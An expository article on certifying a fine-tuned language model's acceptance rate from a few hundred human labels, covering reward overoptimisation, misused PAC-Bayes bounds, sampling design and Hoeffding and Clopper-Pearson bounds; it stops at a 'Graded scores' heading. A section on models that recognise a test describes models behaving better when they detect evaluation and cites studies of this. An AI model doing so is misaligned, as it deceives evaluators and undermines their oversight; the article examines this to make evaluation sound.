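# Certifying a fine-tuned model's true reward from a small number of human labels

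## What a certificate says, and why training statistics cannot replace it

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible text response. It then draws one response at random according to those probabilities. After the main training on large amounts of text, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further toward a narrower goal, such as giving answers that people find helpful. They then need to know how good the fine-tuned model is. Training produces many statistics, but none measures quality directly, and trustworthy human judgements are few because they cost money. Certification is a statistical method that uses those few judgements to guarantee a minimum quality for the model, with a known limit on how often the guarantee fails.

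The best-known way to fine-tune a model toward human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first train the language model on good example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person will prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, called the proxy reward because it stands in for human opinion that would take too long to collect at every training step. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to increase the proxy reward of its responses, minus a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is the language model as it was at the start of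 this stage.

A gold label is a careful human judgement of one response, which the evaluator treats as correct. Here it is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". A judge is a model that scores responses in place of a human, cheaply but imperfectly. For instance, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether a generated summary beat a human-written one.

The quantity to certify is the gold reward, the average gold label that the model would receive if people could label everything. Write $\rho$ for the prompt population (the stated distribution of prompts), $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ for the model's distribution over responses to prompt $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the gold label of response $y$. Then

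$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

With accept/reject labels, $G$ is the acceptance rate. It depends on the prompts and raters as much as on the model. It may also differ from the intended value, the quantity the developer wanted the labels to measure.

A certificate is the statement that the gold reward is at least $L$, where $L$ comes from a procedure satisfying

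$$\Pr\big(L\le G(\pi)\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

$L$ is a lower confidence bound on the gold reward $G$. The developer fixes the error level $\delta$ in advance, often at 0.05, to limit the probability that $L$ exceeds $G$. This probability is over the random draw of the sample, because $L$ depends on the sampled prompts and responses while $G$ is a fixed unknown number. With $\delta = 0.05$, a developer who repeated the whole procedure many times would overstate the gold reward at most one time in twenty.

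Suppose a developer can release a fine-tuned model only after showing that people accept more than 70% of its responses. Raters label 400 responses and accept 300. The observed rate is 75%, but a model with a true rate of 69% would occasionally reach 75% by chance in a sample of this size. The developer therefore needs an $L$ above 0.70, which is less than 5 points below the observed rate. The training logs also contain thousands of rising proxy reward scores and track how far the model has moved from the reference model. The developer might want to use these statistics as additional evidence for the certificate.

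### Why a rising proxy reward proves nothing

A response can earn a high proxy reward because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces both kinds of response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyzes the mildest case, in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. The expected gain in gold reward is then the gain in proxy reward multiplied by the fraction of the proxy's variance that comes from the gold reward. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, the expected gold gain is half the proxy gain.

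That would be tolerable, since the gold reward would at least keep rising. The worse case is when training leads the model to produce responses unlike any in the reward model's own data. Suppose longer answers were better throughout the comparisons. The reward model then scores longer answers higher, even well past the length where adding more stops helping.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the damage done by optimising against a proxy reward. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy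 reward. The gold model could score every response, so they could track both rewards. As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

They plotted these curves against policy divergence, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the response distributions of the fine-tuned model and the reference model:

$$K=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

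The divergence is zero when the two models respond identically, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For best-of-$n$ sampling it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so keeping the best of 60,000 responses gives a divergence of about 10 nats. With $d=\sqrt{K}$, Gao and colleagues found that the gold gain followed $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ for best-of-$n$ sampling and $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ for reinforcement learning. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$. They chose the form of this curve using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats.

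A developer could use such a curve to stop at the peak only after fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which change with the size of the reward model, the amount of comparison data and the optimisation method. Fitting them requires gold labels. The policy divergence at which one method peaks also does not carry over to another, since reinforcement learning reached a far greater divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same progress.

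The problem persists without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train the language model directly on human comparisons, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a summarisation task. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Performance again rose and then fell as the permitted divergence grew, and many of the runs with the loosest limits did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

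### A ceiling on what training can gain

Theory has since caught up with part of this picture. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, bound the gold gain $\Delta$, which is the fine-tuned model's expected gold reward minus the reference model's:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

$K$ is the budget for policy divergence and $M$ is the number of human comparisons in the preference data. The other symbols come from an idealised model with a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For each prompt, a random fraction $p$ of these responses is admissible, so $p$ measures how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

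Each half of the minimum has a short proof. For the first, an entropy inequality gives $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and the best choice of $t$ turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the second, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses. Any response outside that group has average expected quality, as far as the data can reveal, so the gain must come from picking well inside it. On average at most $2pM$ of its members are admissible for a given prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ in expectation. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of gaining nothing.)

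With 300,000 comparisons, $p=0.01$ and $K=10$, the data term is about 8.7 and the ceiling is about $4.2\sigma$. The ceiling would rise very slowly with more comparisons and would not rise with more divergence.

This result is useful for planning a training run, but it cannot certify a model because it only bounds the gain from above. A policy trained on the same comparisons to always choose the loser would have a negative gain and still satisfy the inequality. Aouad and colleagues also prove a lower bound of nearly the same form, but it shows only that comparison pairs, a reference policy and a proxy can be constructed so that the optimised policy gains at least a given amount on average over random rewards. It does not guarantee a gain for the particular model a developer has trained.

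Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-$N$ selection, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold gain, compared with 57.1% for a line in $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm in that setting. But the researchers located each peak by checking the gold reward at every $N$, which a developer with 400 labels cannot do.

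### Two quantities called KL

A more technical mistake is to insert the KL divergence from the training logs into a PAC-Bayes bound. PAC-Bayes bounds are a family of results in statistical learning theory that guarantee a model's performance on new data from its performance on its training data. These bounds also contain a KL divergence, so a developer may be inclined to make the substitution, which looks respectable because it relies on a genuine theorem.

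In a PAC-Bayes bound the analyst writes down a probability distribution $P$ over possible models before seeing the data. This is the prior. Training then leads to another distribution $Q$ over models, the posterior, and the guarantee covers the average performance of models drawn from $Q$. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state a standard version for losses. For rewards between 0 and 1 it reads as follows: with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

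$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[G(h)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat G(h)]-\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}} ,$$

where $\hat G(h)$ is the average reward of model $h$ on the $n$ examples.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) explains where the KL term comes from. If someone picks the best of $m$ candidate models on a data set, the winner's score is partly luck, so a valid bound must hold for all $m$ candidates together. This adds a $\log m$ term inside the square root. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ plays the same role when there are infinitely many candidates. It measures how far the distribution over models moved from $P$ to $Q$ in response to the data. Because it is divided by the number of examples $n$, a given KL loosens the bound less as $n$ grows.

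Now the mistake. The log reports a policy divergence of 10 nats, training used $n=10{,}000$ prompts, and $\delta=0.05$. The logarithm comes to 8.3, and

$$\sqrt{\frac{10+8.3}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.030 .$$

The developer announces that the model's true quality is no more than 3 points below its training score. The arithmetic is right, but the 3-point figure is meaningless because ten nats is a distance between two distributions over responses, and the theorem uses a distance between two distributions over models.

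For an ordinary fine-tuned model with a continuous prior, such as a Gaussian over its weights, the correct figure is infinite, because training yields one exact setting of the weights and a continuous prior gives any single setting probability zero. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gets a finite value by compressing the entire fine-tuning update of a 4-billion-parameter model into 3,984 numbers with five possible values each. Describing the update still took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, or roughly 2,400 to 5,500 nats. With those figures and 10,000 examples, the margin in the formula above would be 35 to 53 points. Zhu and colleagues reached useful bounds, within 6 to 11 points of measured accuracy, because they had between 439,000 and 2.5 million training tasks and a program that could check every answer, whereas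 human judgements are not available in such quantities.

The substitution can also make the margin look better than it is, but not worse, provided that averaging the models in $P$ gives the reference model's response distribution and averaging those in $Q$ gives the fine-tuned model's. Averaging can only discard information, so the policy divergence is then at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, the term it replaces.

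The two ideas are easy to confuse because some papers connect them. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) treats a policy as a mixture of predictors and associates the PAC-Bayes prior with the policy that collected the data, but the KL term in its bound still compares the mixing distributions $Q$ and $P$. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use both quantities in one analysis but keep them separate. Policy divergence is the training penalty, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ appears only in the sampling error, divided by $2n$.

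Their analysis shows a second fault in the 3-point margin. The training score is an average of proxy rewards, so even a correct PAC-Bayes calculation would bound only the proxy reward on new prompts. Tang and colleagues need a separate term for the gap between the learned reward and the target reward. That term grows as the model moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on, and adding prompts does not shrink it.

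### What policy divergence does bound

Policy divergence is not useless. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, it limits how far the gold reward can have moved from the reference model's. Both models face the same prompts, and raters apply the same standard to both, so the divergence between the two distributions of labels cannot exceed the divergence between the two distributions of responses. Pinsker's inequality, which Alquier gives for two acceptance rates $a$ and $b$, says that the divergence between the labels is at least $2(a-b)^2$. Together these give

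$$|G(\pi)-G(\pi_{\rm ref})|\le\sqrt{K/2} .$$

The ceiling $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ of Aouad and colleagues has the same form, and the two are equal when $\sigma=1/2$, the largest standard deviation possible for a reward between 0 and 1.

At a divergence of 0.02 nats, the acceptance rate can change by at most 10 points. If the developer already had a certificate that people accept at least 82% of the reference model's responses, people would accept at least 72% of the fine-tuned model's responses, which clears the 70% threshold without new labels. But this only extends an existing certificate to a nearby model, and that certificate required labels of its own. The calculation also needs the true divergence. Tang and colleagues point out that many training programs clip extreme log-ratios before averaging them, so the logged figure may be off.

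The limit quickly becomes too loose to be useful. Keeping the better of two responses gives a divergence of 0.19 nats, which allows a change of up to 31 points. From 2 nats on, the limit is at least 100 points, the full length of the scale, so it rules out nothing. At the 10 nats in the worked mistake, the limit is 224 points.

A small divergence does not make the proxy reward more reliable, either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study reward models with heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the reference model's proxy rewards have such a tail, then for any target and any nonzero divergence, some policy within that divergence has an average proxy reward above the target. To raise the average by about $c$, the policy makes responses with a proxy reward above $t$ occur with probability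 about $c/t$. The divergence this requires shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

Suppose the reference model produces a certain kind of gibberish once in a million responses, and the reward model scores it at 10,000. A policy that produces it once in a thousand responses has a policy divergence of about 0.006 nats. Its average proxy reward has risen by 10, while its acceptance rate has changed by at most 0.1 percentage points, presumably downward. The training log would show a large increase in reward with almost no drift, which is also how an ideal training run would look.

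The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, and a bounded reward rules the effect out. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. To learn whether a reward model's errors meet these conditions on a given fine-tuned model's responses, a developer would again have to collect gold labels for those responses.

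### Measuring the finished model

The complexity term disappears when the gold labels are on the finished model's own responses. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, like the $\log m$ before it, accounts for the possibility that someone chose the model because it happened to do well on the same data used to evaluate it. This cannot happen if the developer freezes the model before drawing the prompts. Each label is then an independent draw with expected value $G(\pi)$. Alquier's bound for one fixed predictor therefore has a margin of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which does not depend on the model's size, its training or its distance from the reference model. This is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of about 6 points at 400 labels.

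Work on RLHF bounds supports this. Tang and colleagues prove one theorem for a policy fixed in advance and another for a policy that someone selects after seeing the evaluation data, and only the second contains $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. The main bound of Zhu and colleagues includes a penalty of thousands of bits for description length. This penalty disappears entirely when they test a model on a labelled set that they did not use to choose it.

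So the developer with 400 labels can ignore how the model was produced, provided the labels weren't used to produce or select it. If the developer had labelled responses from $m$ versions of the model and kept the one with the most acceptances, $\log m$ would be back under the square root.

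## Stating the claim and drawing the sample

Before paying for labels, the developer has to write down the claim: what to measure, how high it must be, how often the procedure may fail, which prompts count, and exactly which system answers them. A developer who settles these points after seeing the labels can usually find some version of the claim that the data happen to support, and then $\delta$ no longer limits the chance of a false certificate. *Best Practice* (2026), from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, likewise tells evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, partly because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards.

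### The target, the threshold and the error level

The acceptance rate is the simplest target. Raters make one yes-or-no decision per response, and the result is an absolute number that a release rule can use. However, it counts a barely adequate response as much as an excellent one. A mean score, say on a scale from 1 to 7, keeps that distinction, but it is the wrong choice if the developer mainly fears bad responses, because a few brilliant responses can make up for a few terrible ones.

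The third option is the win rate against the reference model. Raters see both models' responses to a prompt and pick the better one. This suits a developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning helped. But a model can beat a poor reference model 60% of the time and still give responses that few people would accept. A win rate also ignores margins, so the new model could win narrowly on 60% of prompts and lose badly on the rest. The release rule in the running example sets an absolute standard, so the acceptance rate is the natural choice.

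The threshold matters most for planning. A valid lower bound $L$ holds whatever the threshold, but the number of labels needed depends on how far the true rate is likely to be above the threshold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating this number beforehand with a power analysis, which gives the chance that a study of a given size will detect a real effect. In the example, if the model's true acceptance rate is 75%, 400 labels would put $L$ above the 70% threshold only about 70% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% takes nearly 700 labels.

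For a comparison with the reference model, the threshold is often a tolerance, such as "no more than 2 points worse". The method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance, because someone who has just measured a 3-point drop will be tempted to decide that a 4-point drop would have been acceptable.

The 5% error level is only a convention. Moving to 1% roughly doubles the number of labels needed for the same margin. The extra labels are probably worth collecting when a bad release would be hard to undo, and less so when the developer can withdraw the model the same day.

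### The system and the prompt population

The claim has to specify the model's weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation), the tools the model can call and the sampling settings, because all of these affect its responses.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results less noisy. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and it is the setting evaluators are most tempted to change. In Miller's example, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly varies evenly between 1/3 and 1 from question to question. At normal temperature it gets 67% right on average. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer and gets 75% right, so testing it at zero would overstate the deployed system's accuracy by 8 points.

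The prompt population needs the same care. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two quantities that people report under one name. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed list of questions, while generalised accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy has a wider confidence interval because the interval also accounts for chance in which questions were included. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

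A certificate about users concerns the generalised quantity. With a ready-made benchmark, the wider population is imaginary, and Miller calls it hypothetical and unseen. A developer with logs of real use can do better by sampling from an actual list, such as all prompts that users sent in October. The developer still has to choose how to weight the prompts, because counting each one equally gives a person who sends a thousand prompts a thousand times the weight of someone who sends one. Privacy rules can also narrow the population. OpenAI, for instance, analysed ChatGPT traffic only from users who allow the company to use their data. A certificate from such a sample applies to those users, and to others only if they ask similar things.

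### Why the draw must be random

Suppose staff choose which responses to label, and let $s(x,y)$ be the chance that they pick response $y$ to prompt $x$. The expected acceptance rate among the labelled responses is then approximately

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,r]}{\mathbb{E}[s]}=G+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,r)}{\mathbb{E}[s]} .$$

The last term is the bias. It is zero if the chance of selection is unrelated to quality, and it does not shrink as the number of labels grows.

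Staff who choose interesting cases to label often pick failures, which makes the model look worse than it is. This wastes effort but does not produce a false certificate. Staff can just as easily favor good responses, because people skip long, tedious or confusing ones and stop at the impressive ones. If staff are twice as likely to label a response that deserves acceptance as one that does not, a model with a true acceptance rate of 60% will show 75% on average, or 300 acceptances out of 400, and the labels alone will not distinguish it from the model in the running example.

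Random sampling does not require equal chances, only known ones. Perhaps 5% of prompts are medical and the developer wants half of the 400 labels to come from them. Each medical label then gets a weight of $0.05/0.5=0.1$ and every other label a weight of $0.95/0.5=1.9$, which restores the right proportions in the overall average. The price is precision. A common approximation for the effective sample size, the number of simple independent labels that would be equally precise, is

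$$n_{\rm eff}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of label $i$. Here it gives about 221, so the developer learns more about medical prompts and less about the total. (A judge's scores can also guide which prompts to label, provided that the probabilities stay known.) When staff simply pick what catches their eye, nobody knows $s$, and no weights can repair the sample.

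A random sample can also become biased after it is drawn, when raters leave some responses unlabelled. If the developer draws 420 responses and raters give up on 20 of them, dropping those 20 means the remaining 400 are no longer a random sample. The safe course is to count the 20 as rejections. With 300 acceptances, the observed rate would then be 71.4% instead of 75%.

### Testing both models on the same prompts

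If the claim is that fine-tuning helped, the developer can save a great deal by giving both models the same prompts. Suppose the new and old models each answer the same 400 prompts. On 10% of prompts raters accept only the new model's response, and on 5% they accept only the old one's. They accept both on 65% and neither on 20%, so the acceptance rates are 75% and 70%. The difference for each prompt is 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error of its average (the typical size of its random error) is

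$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10+0.05-(0.10-0.05)^2}{400}}\approx 0.019 .$$

With separate samples of 400 prompts for each model, it would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25+0.70\times0.30}{400}}\approx 0.032 .$$

The 5-point improvement is 2.6 standard errors in the paired design but only 1.6 with separate samples. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 1.64, so only the paired design shows a significant improvement, though separate samples come close. To match the paired design's precision with separate samples, the developer would need almost 1,080 prompts for each model.

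Pairing helps because some prompts are easy or hard for both models. Miller shows that it reduces the variance of the difference by $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B)/n$, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' expected scores on the same prompt. Randomness in the responses does not cancel, because each model samples independently. Pairing also helps little with the running example's main claim, because the standard error of the new model's own acceptance rate is still 0.022 however many other models answered the same prompts.

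### Several responses to one prompt

Good prompts may be harder to find than responses, which takes only another run of the model. The developer might therefore draw 100 prompts and label four responses to each. That makes 400 labels, but if the model handles a prompt well once, it will probably do so again. With $m$ responses per prompt and a correlation of $c$ between labels for the same prompt, the effective sample size is

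$$n_{\rm eff}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}=\frac{400}{1+3\times0.5}=160 .$$

The standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.034. An observed rate of 75% is then 1.5 standard errors above the threshold instead of 2.3, so the certificate fails.

The loss can be larger on real tests. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions carry roughly as much information as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, the factor was 1.88. Clusters can also form around a single user, a long conversation or a template that many users copy. An analyst can account for clusters with a clustered standard error, which adds the products of deviations within each cluster to the usual variance. An analyst can also avoid them by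 drawing only one prompt from each user.

Errors of this kind affect how far a certificate can be trusted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If standard errors were half their proper size, a bound that should fail 5% of the time would fail about 20% of the time.

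How much a repeated response adds depends on the task. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%: word problems about simple tables, and judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more between questions and were more consistent on any one question, so a second answer to the same question would add less information there than on the logic questions. If the total number of labels is fixed and prompts are plentiful, one response per prompt is always at least as good as several, because new prompts reduce both sources of variation. Extra responses help when prompts are scarce. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer per question cuts the variance by a third, but further answers can't cut it by more than two thirds in total.

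### When users start asking other things

A certificate for October's prompts does not by itself apply to March's. Suppose half of the 400 prompts were about coding and half asked for personal advice. Raters accepted 170 of the 200 coding responses (85%) and 130 of the 200 advice responses (65%), 300 in all. By March, advice accounts for 80% of use. Even if the model is as good at each task as before, the expected acceptance rate is now $0.2\times0.85+0.8\times0.65=0.69$, below the threshold.

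The developer can find this out without new labels, because the logs show the mix of prompts. The calculation amounts to weighting each old label by the ratio of its prompt's probability in March to its probability in October. This ratio is 0.4 for coding and 1.6 for advice. The same formula as before gives an effective sample size of about 294.

Reweighting works only if every kind of prompt now in use had some chance of entering the original sample and the acceptance rate within each category has stayed the same. The first condition is necessary because reweighting cannot make up for missing labels. The second can fail if, for example, users' coding questions have become harder, which cannot be detected from the category counts. A cruder guarantee needs neither condition. If at most a share $s$ of the prompt distribution has changed, the acceptance rate cannot have fallen by more than $s$.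 For a developer who has certified 71%, this covers a change in only 1% of traffic.

### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that the model responds to a given prompt the same way in the test as in use. This assumption fails if its responses depend on signs that the prompt comes from a test. Suppose the model in the running example detects such signs in 160 of the 400 prompts, and raters accept 136 of its responses to those prompts (85%) but only 164 of its responses to the other 240 (68%). The total is still 300 accepted responses, or 75%. If the two groups of prompts are otherwise alike and the model never detects such signs in real use, its deployed acceptance rate is about 68%. More labels would make the 75% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

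Models can tell evaluations from real use to some extent. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer material and with questions chosen to suit each model. Their 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Open-weight models seem to be weaker at this. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 beat chance, with a top score of 0.714.

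These figures measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it raises the question unprompted and acts on the answer. The evidence on that is less clear. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, looked for signs of suspicion in the models' written reasoning. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the episodes with such signs were unsafe, against 39% of those without. This is only a correlation, since some tasks may be both more obviously artificial and easier to handle safely. *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes.

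Interventions are more informative. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and the bias fell sharply in almost every model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried the reverse in 2025. When its researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from expressing awareness of a test, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave. So the effect is real in at least some models. But these experiments concern bias and misconduct, so they do not show how far an ordinary acceptance rate would move.

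Fine-tuning can make the problem worse. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. A developer therefore cannot assume that a test that worked for the reference model still works for the fine-tuned one.

The cleanest remedy is to label responses that the model has already given to real users, since it was not being tested when it gave them, but this requires at least a limited release. Before release, the developer can run the new model on prompts from real conversations. OpenAI researchers did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) and found that three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use, generally much closer than on traditional tests. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*,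 Sheahan and Carroll (2026) propose that evaluators without access to a company's logs use public chat data instead. They note that handwritten prompts can be unrepresentative as well as recognisable, so using prompts from real conversations helps with both problems.

A developer can also compare how often the model mentions a test during evaluation and in real use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. A large gap is a warning, but a small one is weaker evidence because, as the report notes, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

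### Official guidance on uncertainty

Government guidance on these matters is recent and mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft, released in January 2026, that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. In a statistical publication that followed in February, NIST asks evaluators to state whether they mean benchmark or generalised accuracy, calculate the uncertainty accordingly, and disclose the assumptions behind their analysis. It also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each evaluated model. These can give narrower intervals, but a certificate based on a mixed model would be valid only if that model's additional assumptions held.

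In its contribution to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a series by AAIMES Network members, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The institute also asks evaluators to report the model version, temperature, system prompts and intended context of use, and to disclose how far humans checked any automated scoring.

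A release rule like the one in the running example needs only the lower end of such an interval. A two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its lower end is a stricter bound than $\delta=0.05$ requires.

Published work falls well short of even these modest requests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. He also complains that guidelines often call for intervals without naming a method, and that concrete advice tends to assume large benchmarks.

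## Bounds from human labels alone

The developer now has 400 labels from a random sample, 300 of them acceptances, and must compute a lower confidence bound $L$ from them. Several formulas do this with a proven error guarantee, but some give an $L$ above 70% and others give one below it.

### Hoeffding's inequality, step by step

Let $X_i$ be the label of response $i$ and $\hat G$ the average label, which is 0.75 here. The simplest lower bound subtracts a fixed margin from this average, $L=\hat G-\varepsilon$. The bound fails when $\hat G$ exceeds the true rate $G$ by more than $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ must be large enough that this happens with probability at most $\delta$. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves the required inequality in four steps.

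The first step uses Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative and averages $A$, it reaches $t$ with probability at most $A/t$. (If it reached $t$ more often, those occasions alone would pull the average above $A$.) For any $\lambda>0$, applying this to the exponential of the total overshoot gives

$$\Pr(\hat G-G\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\lambda\sum_i (X_i-G)}\Big].$$

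Next, because the labels are independent, the expectation on the right splits into a product of $n$ expectations. Without independence, both the proof and its conclusion can fail. For example, if every label were a copy of the first, the average would be 0 or 1 no matter how many labels the developer bought.

The third step, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that each of the $n$ factors is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The logarithm of each factor has value and slope zero at $\lambda=0$, and its curvature never exceeds 1/4, the largest possible variance of a quantity between 0 and 1.

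It remains to choose $\lambda$. The bound is now $e^{n\lambda^2/8-\lambda n\varepsilon}$, which is smallest at $\lambda=4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This choice does not depend on the labels, so the developer can make it in advance. Setting the result equal to $\delta$ gives

$$L=\hat G-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With 400 labels and $\delta=0.05$ the margin is 0.061, so $L=0.689$ and the model misses the 70% threshold.

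Hoeffding's bound assumes only that the labels are independent and lie between 0 and 1, so it also covers graded scores once the developer rescales them to that range. It still holds if the developer draws prompts without replacement from a finite list, such as October's logs, because when the sample average rises above the list's true average, the remaining prompts average below it and later draws tend to bring the sample average back down.

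### The exact binomial bound

With accept/reject labels the developer doesn't need an inequality, because the number of acceptances follows a binomial distribution that depends only on $n$ and $G$. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, uses that distribution directly. If raters accept $x$ of $n$ responses, $L$ is the rate at which a count of $x$ or more would have probability exactly $\delta$:

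$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}L^k(1-L)^{n-k}=\delta .$$

$L$ is the $\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $x$ and $n-x+1$, which statistical software can compute. In the running example, a model with a true rate of 70% would get 300 or more acceptances only 1.6% of the time. This is below 5%, so we can rule out 70%. The chance reaches 5% at a true rate of 0.712, so $L = 0.712$ and the model passes.

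Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, confirm that this method never errs more often than its stated level, but they call it wastefully conservative and recommend it only to people who insist on a strict guarantee, as a certificate does. The method is conservative because acceptances come in whole numbers, but the effect is small here. With 400 labels the pass mark is 296, which a model with a true acceptance rate of 70% would reach about 4.4% of the time. A pass mark of 295 would raise that to about 5.6%, above the stated level.

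Hoeffding's pass mark is 305, and the observed count of 300 lies between the two pass marks. Both methods are valid, but Hoeffding's is looser. For a 70% model, its formula limits the chance of 300 or more acceptances to 13.5%, while the true chance is 1.6%. Part of the gap comes from the lemma, which allows for a variance of 1/4, although the labels of a 70% model have a variance of 0.21. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that Hoeffding's original paper also contains a sharper version based on the variance of yes-or-no outcomes, which lowers the limit from 13.5% to 8.5%. The rest of the gap comes from Markov's inequality.

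### Graded scores

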